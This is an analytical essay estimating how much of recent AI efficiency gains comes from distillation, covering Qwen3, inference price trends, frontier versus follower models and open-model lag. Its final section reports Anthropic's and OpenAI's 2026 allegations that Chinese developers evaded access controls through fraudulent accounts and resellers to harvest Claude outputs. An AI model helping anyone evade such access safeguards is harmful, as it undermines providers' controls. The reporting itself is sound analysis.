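The mixture-of-experts design accounts for part of the 11× saving, which limits how much synthetic text could have contributed. Published estimates of the design's benefit vary widely, but 2× to 7× is a reasonable range at large scale. Dividing 11 by those figures leaves a factor of 1.6 to 5.5 for everything else, or 19% to 71% of the saving on a log scale. That remainder includes any effect of synthetic text, along with better filtering, better training methods and any other improvement. The contribution from synthetic text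 could be very small, and this can't be ruled out because Alibaba hasn't published a version of the model trained without it.

Counting the compute used to write the text would probably reduce the saving only modestly. Generating a trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If Alibaba generated five trillion tokens this way, that would nearly double the newer model's total and cut the saving from 11-fold to about sixfold. But the company trained eight Qwen3 models, and dividing the generation compute equally among them would leave a saving of nearly tenfold. Alibaba may also have used smaller models, which need less compute, to write much of the text.

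If Qwen2.5-72B wrote some of the student's training text, counting all of Qwen2.5-72B's training compute toward the student would make the comparison meaningless, because a student's total compute under that rule always exceeds its teacher's.

### A one-time or a continuing gain?

A fixed saving from distillation explains a smaller share of a steady trend the longer the trend lasts. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given score falls tenfold a year for two years, or 100-fold in total. If developers adopted distillation during those years and it gave a tenfold saving, everything else contributed the other factor of 10, or about 3.2× a year. Distillation then accounts for half the gain on a log scale.

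If the trend lasted six years, the total would be a millionfold. The same tenfold saving would then be only a sixth of the gain, and the rest would amount to 6.8× a year. Distillation's share is ln M / (T × ln g), where M is the saving from distillation, T is the number of years and g is the measured annual gain. For g = 10:

| One-time saving from distillation | Share over two years | Annual gain without it | Share over six years | Annual gain without it |
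|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 24% | 5.8× | 8% | 8.3× |
| 10× | 50% | 3.2× | 17% | 6.8× |
| 30× | 74% | 1.8× | 25% | 5.7× |

Much of the evidence for very fast catch-up covers less than two years, so a one-time gain could explain a lot of it. In that case, a forecaster who extended the two-year rate would expect tenfold gains every year, even though the underlying rate was 3.2× a year.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that inventing distillation gives small models a large one-time improvement. After that, the commenter said, small distilled models improve only as fast as the large models they learn from.

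The essay's author replied that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. One developer might distil an older model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and another might get the same score by distilling a newer model into a student with 40 billion. If both students trained on the same number of tokens, the smaller one would need 2.5 times less training compute. The compute needed for a fixed score could therefore keep falling as teachers improved. The commenter largely accepted this for students of a fixed size.

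The example shows that distilled models can keep improving, but it doesn't show that distillation causes the improvement. Models without teachers might have become 2.5 times more efficient over the same period. What matters is the change in M, the factor by which a teacher reduces the student's training compute at a given date:

measured gain = gain without teachers × (M at the end / M at the start)

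Distillation adds to the trend only while M keeps rising. If M rose from 1 to 10, distillation contributed a factor of 10. If M was 10 throughout, distillation made every student look efficient but contributed nothing to the trend.

**Better teachers** could raise M because they benefit from growing training compute as well as better methods, while a small model trained alone at fixed compute benefits only from better methods. If the compute used to train teachers grows several-fold a year, students may get some of the benefit through the teachers' outputs. The capacity gap limits this benefit for small students, and a teacher helps less as its student trains for longer. Better teachers are therefore more likely to keep raising M for students that are large or learn from written reasoning.

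Wider adoption of distillation can also look like steady progress, even if M is constant for each student. Suppose distillation always gives a tenfold saving, and the share of new models with a teacher rises from 10% to 60% in two years. Average efficiency on a logarithmic scale then rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, which a regression on all models would record as progress of about 1.8× a year. A line through record-setting models would show a single tenfold drop, when the first efficient student appeared. In either case, the gain stops once every developer uses a teacher.

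Developers can also find better ways to use a teacher, as they did when they moved from copying its answers to copying its reasoning and then to on-policy distillation. M keeps rising as long as these methods improve, although the improvement is itself algorithmic progress.

If a student inherits its parent's weights and only the student's own training compute is counted, M has no upper limit. A developer who copied the parent unchanged would have a capable model with no counted training compute. The less a developer prunes, the less retraining the student needs, so its measured efficiency can rise just because more of its capability comes from the parent's uncounted training.

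There is little evidence on whether M has risen in practice. The closest thing to a test is Ho's comparison of the most efficient models, in which adding the known distilled models barely steepened the trend. A roughly constant M would produce this result, but so would a rising M among models whose teachers nobody had identified.

### What share the evidence allows

We can roughly limit distillation's share of the gain using Scher's line for a score of 20 on the Intelligence Index. The compute needed to reach that score fell about 150-fold in 28 months.

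Experiments without a teacher give a rough idea of how much of the gain this other progress could explain. The grid of old and new recipes and datasets showed a gain of about 1.6× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1× a year from changes to the training method. Over 28 months, these rates compound to a factor of 3 to 6. The remaining factor of about 27 to 52, or 65% to 79% of the gain, would come from distillation and everything else the experiments exclude.

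Distillation accounts for only part of that gain. Reasoning, other post-training and preparation for the tests also contributed, and errors in the compute figures make record lines too steep. If reasoning separately contributed a factor of 10, only a factor of 3 to 5 remains, or 20% to 33% of the gain. However, many small models learned to reason from a teacher's examples, so distillation may account for some of that tenfold gain too.

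Direct comparisons of students trained with and without a teacher support the lower figure. In pre-training, the best distillation recipes saved about 3×. On a log scale, that would be 22% of a 150-fold fall, assuming that the last models in the trend were distilled and GPT-4 wasn't. By contrast, more than half of Minitron's gain came from its parent model.

Together these comparisons suggest that distillation accounts for between a fifth and four-fifths of catch-up progress over roughly two years. Scher's line for a score of 20 falls by about 9× a year, and without distillation it would fall by between 1.5× and 5.6× a year. The range is wide because the methods in the teacher-free experiments may work better at larger scale, and because the training data of most small models is secret. A particular pair of models can fall outside the range. For example, if synthetic text contributed nothing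 to Qwen3-30B-A3B's pre-training, distillation's share of the elevenfold saving between the base models would be zero.

Distillation probably accounts for a larger share of the measured gain in trend lines drawn through record-setting models than in regressions on all models, because a model is more likely to set a record if the compute used to train its parent or teacher isn't counted. This is how Minitron 4B became the smallest model from a major developer to pass the 15% threshold.

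Alibaba could narrow the range by repeating Qwen3-30B-A3B's pre-training with ordinary text in place of the text that Qwen2.5 wrote. Another regression on the same models would do little to narrow it. A full repeat would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but even training a smaller model both ways would show how much of the compute saving came from the older models' text.

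## Has the cost of running a model of given capability fallen too?

The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Software improvements of all kinds account for perhaps 3× a year of that. Developers distil models mainly to make them cheap to run, so distillation should affect the cost of using AI as well as training compute. It is probably an important cause of the 3× fall, but models that use only some of their parameters for each token could have contributed just as much.

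### Tokens, tasks and operations

Companies sell access to their models by the token, usually quoting a price per million. Customers care more about the price of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses:

price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

The inference compute for the task is the number of tokens times the operations per token. Operations per token are roughly twice the number of parameters in use. The cost per operation depends on the hardware and on how fully the serving software uses it. The markup is the selling price divided by the cost, and it is below 1 if the company sells at a loss. The price per token is the operations per token times the cost per operation times the markup, so it leaves out the number of tokens.

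That omission matters most for reasoning models. Here is a hypothetical example with three models that answer the same question:

| | Older model | Reasoning model | Concise reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Tokens per question | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Inference compute per question | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP |
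| Price per question | $0.005 | $0.005 | $0.001 |

The reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token as the older model but uses ten times as many tokens, so answering a question costs the same and takes the same inference compute. The customer may still pay less per correct answer. If the older model answers half the questions correctly and the reasoning model answers 80%, the price per correct answer falls from 1 cent to about 0.6 cents. OpenAI recommends that businesses use a broader version of this measure, dividing the full cost of the work, including staff time and retries, by the number of tasks done to the required standard.

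The price per token can also rise while the price per task falls. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million at low reasoning effort. The total cost fell only about threefold, so GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much per token.

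### A price cut without a new model

A model's price can also change without any change to the model. In March 2026, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that by the end of July, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 at about one-thirteenth of the price per token.

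Most of that reduction came from a single announcement. On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% (Willison, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). Before the cut, Luna was only 2.5 times cheaper per token than GPT-5.4. OpenAI says better serving software, some of it written by its GPT-5.6 Sol model, reduced its serving costs by 20%. That saving would justify only a 20% price cut. The rest of the cut may have come from a smaller markup or from savings that OpenAI didn't report, and outsiders can't tell which.

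Average spending is also a poor guide to the cost of a given capability. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in the latest figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, down from $1.15 in March 2026. But Fortune (2026) also reports that the share of their usage going to frontier models fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September, so some of the drop in price may reflect businesses choosing less capable models.

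### From tenfold to threefold

A study of how much of the fall in prices comes from software has to hold capability fixed, count tokens, and remove the effects of hardware and competition. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to do all of this in *The Price of Progress*. They recovered old prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, took the lowest price any provider charged for each model, and multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

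Their regression relates the logarithm of the price of running a benchmark to the date and the log-odds of the score. The coefficient on the date gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. In their main analysis, they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They ran the regression on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems.

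To reduce the effect of competition, they repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these models, so providers have little room to charge much more than the cost of running them. The team then multiplied the yearly reduction factor by 0.7 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware removed |
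|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4×–11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2×–9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5×–6.8×) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3×–25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9×–11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4×–7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7×–32×) | – | – |

The brackets give 90% intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, where the main analysis had only 13 prices, the data are consistent with no fall.

The hardware adjustment is slightly inconsistent with its source. A factor of 0.7 means that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, but the source the team cites is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would mean a fall of 23%. With that figure, the GPQA result would be 3.5× instead of 3.2×. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which would give 3.1×. These differences are small compared with the width of the intervals.

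The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the yearly price fall on GPQA shrank from 4.6× to 1.2×. After the hardware adjustment it was 0.85×, meaning the price due to software rose slightly. On the mock AIME, the adjusted figure was 1.9×. The researchers think many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test. That is reasonable, but it means the 3× figure applies to customers who always pick the cheapest model at a given capability, not to the average model.

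Restricting the sample to open-weight models may not fully remove the effect of competition either. Suppose hosting companies charged twice their costs in April 2024 and only 1.2 times their costs in November 2025, 19 months later. That alone would lower prices by about 1.4× a year, and correcting for it would reduce the GPQA figure from 3.2× to 2.3×.

The 3× figure is similar to several estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as agreement between two measures of efficiency and gives inference prices half the weight in its combined estimate. But there is no strong reason for the two rates to match. A developer who trains a small model for longer reduces inference compute and increases training compute, so one rate can rise because the other falls.

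The best models have become more expensive to use, even as the price of a given capability has fallen. In the same price data, the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes rising costs per task mainly to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that on the hardest tasks frontier models can complete half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a human. Longer tasks don't explain the rise on GPQA, where the questions stayed the same and higher scores came from larger models and longer reasoning. Among models with the best GPQA scores for their price, holding the price fixed cuts the yearly improvement in log-odds from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on each run. On the mock AIME, the reduction was much smaller, from 2.6 to 2.2.

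### Why other estimates differ so much

Published rates range from under 2× to 900× a year, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Up to March 2025 | Cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | 9×–900× |
| Epoch AI, per task | 2023–2026 | The same, counting tokens used | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per task | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | Models with the best combination of price and score | 5×–10× |
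| The same, open-weight, hardware removed | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | Software's share | About 3× |
| Zhu, per token | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | All models on sale, at equal capability | 1.7× |
| Zhu, per task | Apr 2025 – Jul 2026 | The same, counting tokens used | No clear direction |

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that matched earlier milestones on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40× a year. The fastest falls all came in the final year of the data, so Epoch AI wasn't sure they would last. It has since said that this analysis isn't ideal evidence, because it ignores the longer outputs of reasoning models and is unusually exposed to models trained for the tests. Gundlach's team gives similar reasons for why its own figure is lower, and adds that its data cover a later period and many more models per benchmark.

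In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI published an estimate that accounts for the number of tokens used. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In one example, the cost of answering a GPQA question at a fixed score fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from $0.30 with o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. If the $0.0004 figure uses Luna's price after the July cut, that cut alone accounts for a factor of five.

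The rate depends on the test. Costs fell 39–43% a quarter on games (roughly 7× to 9× a year) and 50–52% on mathematics (roughly 16× to 19× a year). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs fell more slowly on the benchmarks with randomised elements, which developers can't easily train for. That suggests some of the 13× fall comes from preparation for the tests.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how much the whole market's price has fallen at equal capability. Zhu's regression uses all the models on sale that have benchmark scores, whereas most of the other estimates follow the best bargains. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7× (95% interval 1.1× to 2.4×). The average list price rose slightly over those months, so the whole fall came from newer models being more capable. In the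 main estimate, all of the fall came in 2025, and half came in two months when cheap new models appeared.

This rate depends on how far apart models are on the capability scale, as well as on their order. Zhu found signs of possible test leakage in six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the scale. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it lowered the yearly fall from 2.1× to 1.4× under one common correction for measurement error.

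Whether the price per task has risen or fallen depends on the period and method. A single regression on data from April 2025 onward shows prices rising 36% a year. Regressions in rolling 7-month windows, starting in September 2025, show them more than doubling, while 13-month windows, starting in March 2026, show them falling 38% a year. All three intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version. The new figures don't contradict Emberson and Roodman's 13×, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study.

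### Does distillation explain the fall?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason for the 3× yearly fall found by Gundlach's team. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too and reach scores that once required a larger model.

If the proposal is right, the number of parameters needed for a given score should fall quickly. The fall should be fastest for skills that student models learn well from teacher models, and it should begin soon after a large model first reaches the score. There is some evidence for all three predictions, but each result has other explanations.

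*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University, defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 9 billion has a density of 3. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), which summarises the result, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months in a fit to 29 open base models. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 12 each year.

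That is much faster than the 3× fall in software's share of the price. One reason may be that newer models use more tokens. If parameters per task fell 12× and the cost fell only 3×, tokens per task would have to rise fourfold. The densing law also follows record-setting models, which makes its trend steep, as it does for training compute. It covers different models and an earlier period, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

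A rise in density also doesn't show that a model had a teacher. The law's developers attribute it to improvements in data, algorithms and architecture. And because density divides only by parameter count, training a small model on much more text raises it even if the method stays the same. For a training budget of 10²² FLOP, the corrected scaling formula that Gundlach's team used gives an optimum of about 64 training tokens per parameter. Alibaba, for example, trained its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, 70 times as many. This extra training lowers the cost of running a model of given capability, but it isn't software progress, because the saving comes from using more training compute.

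*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the densing law on factual recall, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. It related each model's accuracy to its size and release date. Under the densing law, density doubles every 3.5 months, which would have raised accuracy at a fixed size by about 15 percentage points a year. Accuracy rose by about 1.6 points a year, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. At that rate, the model size needed for a given accuracy would shrink by about 1.3× a year, compared with 11× under the densing law.

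This pattern is little evidence that distillation is the cause. Distillation would produce it, since student models learn reasoning from a teacher more easily than facts, but so would almost any other method of improving small models, since a small model can only store so many facts. The pattern does limit what has become cheaper, because a model that matches an older, larger one in science and mathematics at a fraction of the cost probably stores far fewer facts. Epoch AI similarly warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the fall in costs may partly reflect the choice of tests.

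In Gundlach's price data, the cost of the highest GPQA scores fell 31× a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7×. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter (about 75× a year) when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter (less than 5× a year) two years later. This pattern is consistent with developers quickly distilling each new frontier model and then finding it harder to shrink the student models further.

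Pricing could produce the same pattern. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes the same point. That can't be the whole explanation, because prices also fell faster at higher scores among open-weight models, for which nobody can charge much extra.

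### Sparse models and cheaper arithmetic

The strongest rival explanation is the mixture-of-experts, or sparse, design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, whereas ordinary dense models use all of them. In November 2025, sparse models made up much of the open-weight price frontier for GPQA at moderate and high costs. Dense models were cheapest only at the lowest scores, and none scored much above 60%. A switch to sparse models would therefore also make prices fall fastest at high scores. Gundlach's team notes, however, that the sparse models were often newer, so they may also have had better data and training.

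The two Qwen models that Scher compared show how large the effect can be. The base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B roughly matches that of Qwen2.5-72B but needs about 22 times fewer operations per token. It has only 2.4 times fewer parameters in total, and the remaining factor of 9 comes from using a ninth of them for each token. Sparsity explains less than the full factor of 9, because a dense model with all 30 billion parameters active would normally perform better, but it probably still accounts for much of the saving. The base model was trained before any distillation from larger Qwen3 models, although text written by older Qwen models may have helped.

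Other improvements lower the cost of running a model without reducing the number of operations. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for the parameters by three quarters, and moving data in and out of memory often limits speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the larger model checks them together. Hosting companies have also got better at keeping their chips in use.

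*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that engineering of this kind might make a crude early system 20× cheaper to run and a more mature one 3× cheaper. It argues that such savings can't continue indefinitely, because no chip can be more than 100% busy and no parameter can take less than one bit. This is a good argument against a permanent trend, but a weaker one against a trend lasting 19 months. Any such savings are part of the 3× a year fall in prices, so inference compute must have fallen more slowly than that, unless something else pushed prices up.

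By a rough calculation, distillation could explain about as much of the fall in cost as sparsity. Over the 19 months of Gundlach's data, a fall of 3× a year compounds to 5.7×. In Google's Gemma 2 experiment, a distilled student matched a model 2.5 times its size that had no teacher. If the cheapest models went from having no teacher to having one during those months, and got the same benefit, distillation would account for 53% of the fall on a log scale. Switching from dense to sparse models would account for 40% if it saved 2×, or 63% if it saved 3×.

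Either method could therefore be the main cause. Both calculations assume that the best-value models of April 2024 used neither method. This overstates the change, because some open models were already sparse by then. Better teachers could add to distillation's share, and cheaper serving would reduce both shares. On this evidence, distillation is a plausible main cause of the fall, but nobody has shown that it is.

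### Measuring inference compute directly

Much of the data needed for a better test already exists. Developers of open-weight models publish how many parameters each model uses per token, and Epoch AI records how many tokens models use on its benchmarks. Multiplying the two and doubling the result gives the approximate inference compute for each benchmark run. A regression on those figures would show how quickly inference compute fell at a fixed score, with no need to adjust for hardware, markups or serving software.

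Separating the causes is harder. Researchers would need to record whether each model was sparse, how many tokens it trained on, and whether it learned from a teacher. Sparsity is public and token counts often are, but many developers don't disclose whether they used a teacher. If inference compute fell just as fast among models trained without one, distillation could not be the main cause. But such models may now be too rare to give a reliable trend.

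A developer could get around that by training the same small model with and without a teacher each year, using that year's best teacher and the same ordinary text. The gap would be how many times as many parameters the version without a teacher would need to match the other. If the gap kept growing by close to 3× a year, the essay's explanation would be right. If it stayed around 2.5×, as in Google's experiment, most of the continuing fall in running costs would have to come from something else.

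## Can distillation advance the frontier, or only help others catch up?

Distillation mostly helps developers catch up. It lets a student model reach roughly its teacher's level with less compute, but to get much further, the student has to learn from something other than the teacher, such as practice on problems that a computer can mark. Distillation can still speed up progress at the frontier by reducing the compute needed for that practice. It probably closes part of the gap between followers and the leading models, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show how much.

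### The teacher's level as a ceiling

Epoch AI argues that distillation lets developers reproduce an existing model's abilities with less compute, but doesn't by itself let them build a better model than that one (the "teacher") with the same compute. On a graph of capability against compute, distillation shifts only the part of the line below the teacher's level, so the new line rises earlier and then flattens out at that level.

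The line stays flat only if the developer stops once the student matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a second developer has the same budget. Distillation gets the second developer's student to the teacher's level with a third of that budget, which is about the largest saving Busbridge and colleagues measured in pre-training. If the remaining 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP goes into training that doesn't depend on the teacher, the student can end up better than the teacher for the same counted compute. Including the teacher's training, the total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

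The teacher's owner could skip distillation and put all the new compute into the teacher. But a small student has an advantage in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts at each problem. A model a tenth of the teacher's size can generate ten times as many attempts with the same compute.

### Getting past the teacher

In mathematics and programming, a student model can use feedback from a checker to learn things its teacher can't teach it. A checker is a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem, it will solve 81% of them at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The developer then trains the model on the solutions that the checker marks as correct. The model should then succeed more often at the first attempt, and the developer can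 repeat the process.

Beren Millidge of the AI developer Zyphra says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that this kind of filtering works fine but uses compute a bit inefficiently. Reinforcement learning is more common. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes it in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) as another way of making synthetic data. The developer spends compute finding solutions that pass the checker, then trains the model to produce them. Neither method is distillation in the sense used here, because the model learns from its own outputs.

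Both methods need the model to succeed at least occasionally. If a teacher's examples first raise the model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 attempts to one in ten, finding each correct solution takes about 1,000 times fewer attempts. Distillation can help a frontier developer in this way even if the student eventually surpasses the teacher.

A teacher isn't essential for this. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from a pre-trained model, without first giving it examples of reasoning. Millidge says this worked, though it was less efficient than starting with reasoning traces and the result was slightly odd. Microsoft recently made a point of doing the same. Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because they are now all over the internet.

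A student can also learn from answers its teacher reached by reasoning at length. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, does far better in competition mathematics at high reasoning effort than at low. A developer could collect its high-effort answers and train a copy of the model to reach them in fewer tokens. The copy might then beat the original's low-effort score, but training on those answers alone would be unlikely to take it past the original's high-effort score. To exceed that score, the copy would have to reason at length itself and learn which of its new answers were right.

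Leading developers also pay people for knowledge their models lack. Companies such as Surge and Mercor hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge describes Western developers as distilling from humans, and Chinese developers as distilling from Western models and each other.

Confirmed cases of a released student model outperforming its teacher are hard to find. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, suggests a possible one in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, probably around version 3.5, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus checkpoints (saved versions of the model). But if those checkpoints came from an unreleased Opus that was stronger than the public one, Sonnet may not have outperformed its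 actual teacher.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a frontier model that beat a predecessor with more training compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5, although both figures are uncertain. Its database puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the estimate as speculative. If OpenAI had scaled up GPT-5 as much as earlier versions, pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

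Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. In its illustration, reasoning methods would cut the pre-training cost of matching GPT-4.5's performance tenfold, from about $200 million to $20 million. Using those methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more testing and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

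It's unclear whether GPT-5 had a teacher. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, OpenAI emphasized its use of synthetic data in GPT-5's pre-training. Millidge suspects that Western developers generate such data with their own earlier models, but says he has no inside information. GPT-4.5 is an obvious candidate for the teacher, and Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from it.

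If GPT-5 had no teacher, then post-training can advance the frontier without distillation and with less training compute. If GPT-4.5 was the teacher, distillation may have let GPT-5 reach a good starting point with less compute, but something else must have made it better than GPT-4.5. The teacher might also have been an unreleased model better than both. Interconnects reports that frontier developers use internal-only models to generate synthetic data. We therefore can't use GPT-5 to determine whether student models surpass their teachers.

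The lower figure also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Making a better model with less training compute seems to have required more experiments.

Other leading models also improved without much more training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times as much as GPT-4 did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, used an estimated 1.6 times as much and scores 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Ho thinks better data is probably a more likely explanation for recent progress of this kind than scale-dependent innovations. That data could include text from teacher models, but also human examples and the model's own checked answers.

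### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

| Measure | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, allowing for uncertainty in scores | Jan 2023 – Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| The same | Jan – May 2026 | 4 months |
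| ECI, open model must have the higher score | Jan – May 2026 | 6 months |

The four-month figure relies on a lenient test of whether open models have caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the best model in the world wasn't significantly better. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must instead have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months.

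Open models were also 8 points behind on average. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Other tests give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

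Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can tune models to these tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models poorly. But developers of closed models don't always release their best models, which would make the true gap larger.

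Followers have stayed this close with much less compute. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on the ECI. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though GPT-5's compute is too uncertain for the exact ratio to be reliable. If distillation cut the compute Moonshot needed by a factor of three, other improvements would have to account for a further factor of nearly four.

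### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers of getting part of their progress from American models. OpenAI did so in a letter of 12 February to the US House Select Committee on China, and Mahmood cites the letter in testimony to the same committee. Bloomberg, which saw the letter, quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American developers, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences.

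Anthropic gave figures eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
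| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

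These claims are Anthropic's, and its post includes neither a reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax nor the records outsiders would need to check the claims. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it says the allegations support the limits on chip exports to China that it campaigns for. The US government has since taken a similar position. A White House memo, as reported by ASIS International, warns that foreign developers can use distillation to make products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

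The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the companies gained. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is around 1% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3, but it is a lot for post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's dataset of worked examples had about 20 billion tokens.

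The small number of DeepSeek's exchanges (150,000) isn't enough to establish that they had a negligible effect on its next model, as Lambert expects. By his assumption, they total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, and those models changed a great deal. Lambert may still be right, because some of the exchanges were for grading or censorship and DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model.

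### How much of the catch-up is copying?

Lambert doesn't think distillation is a crucial factor in Chinese developers' post-training results. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

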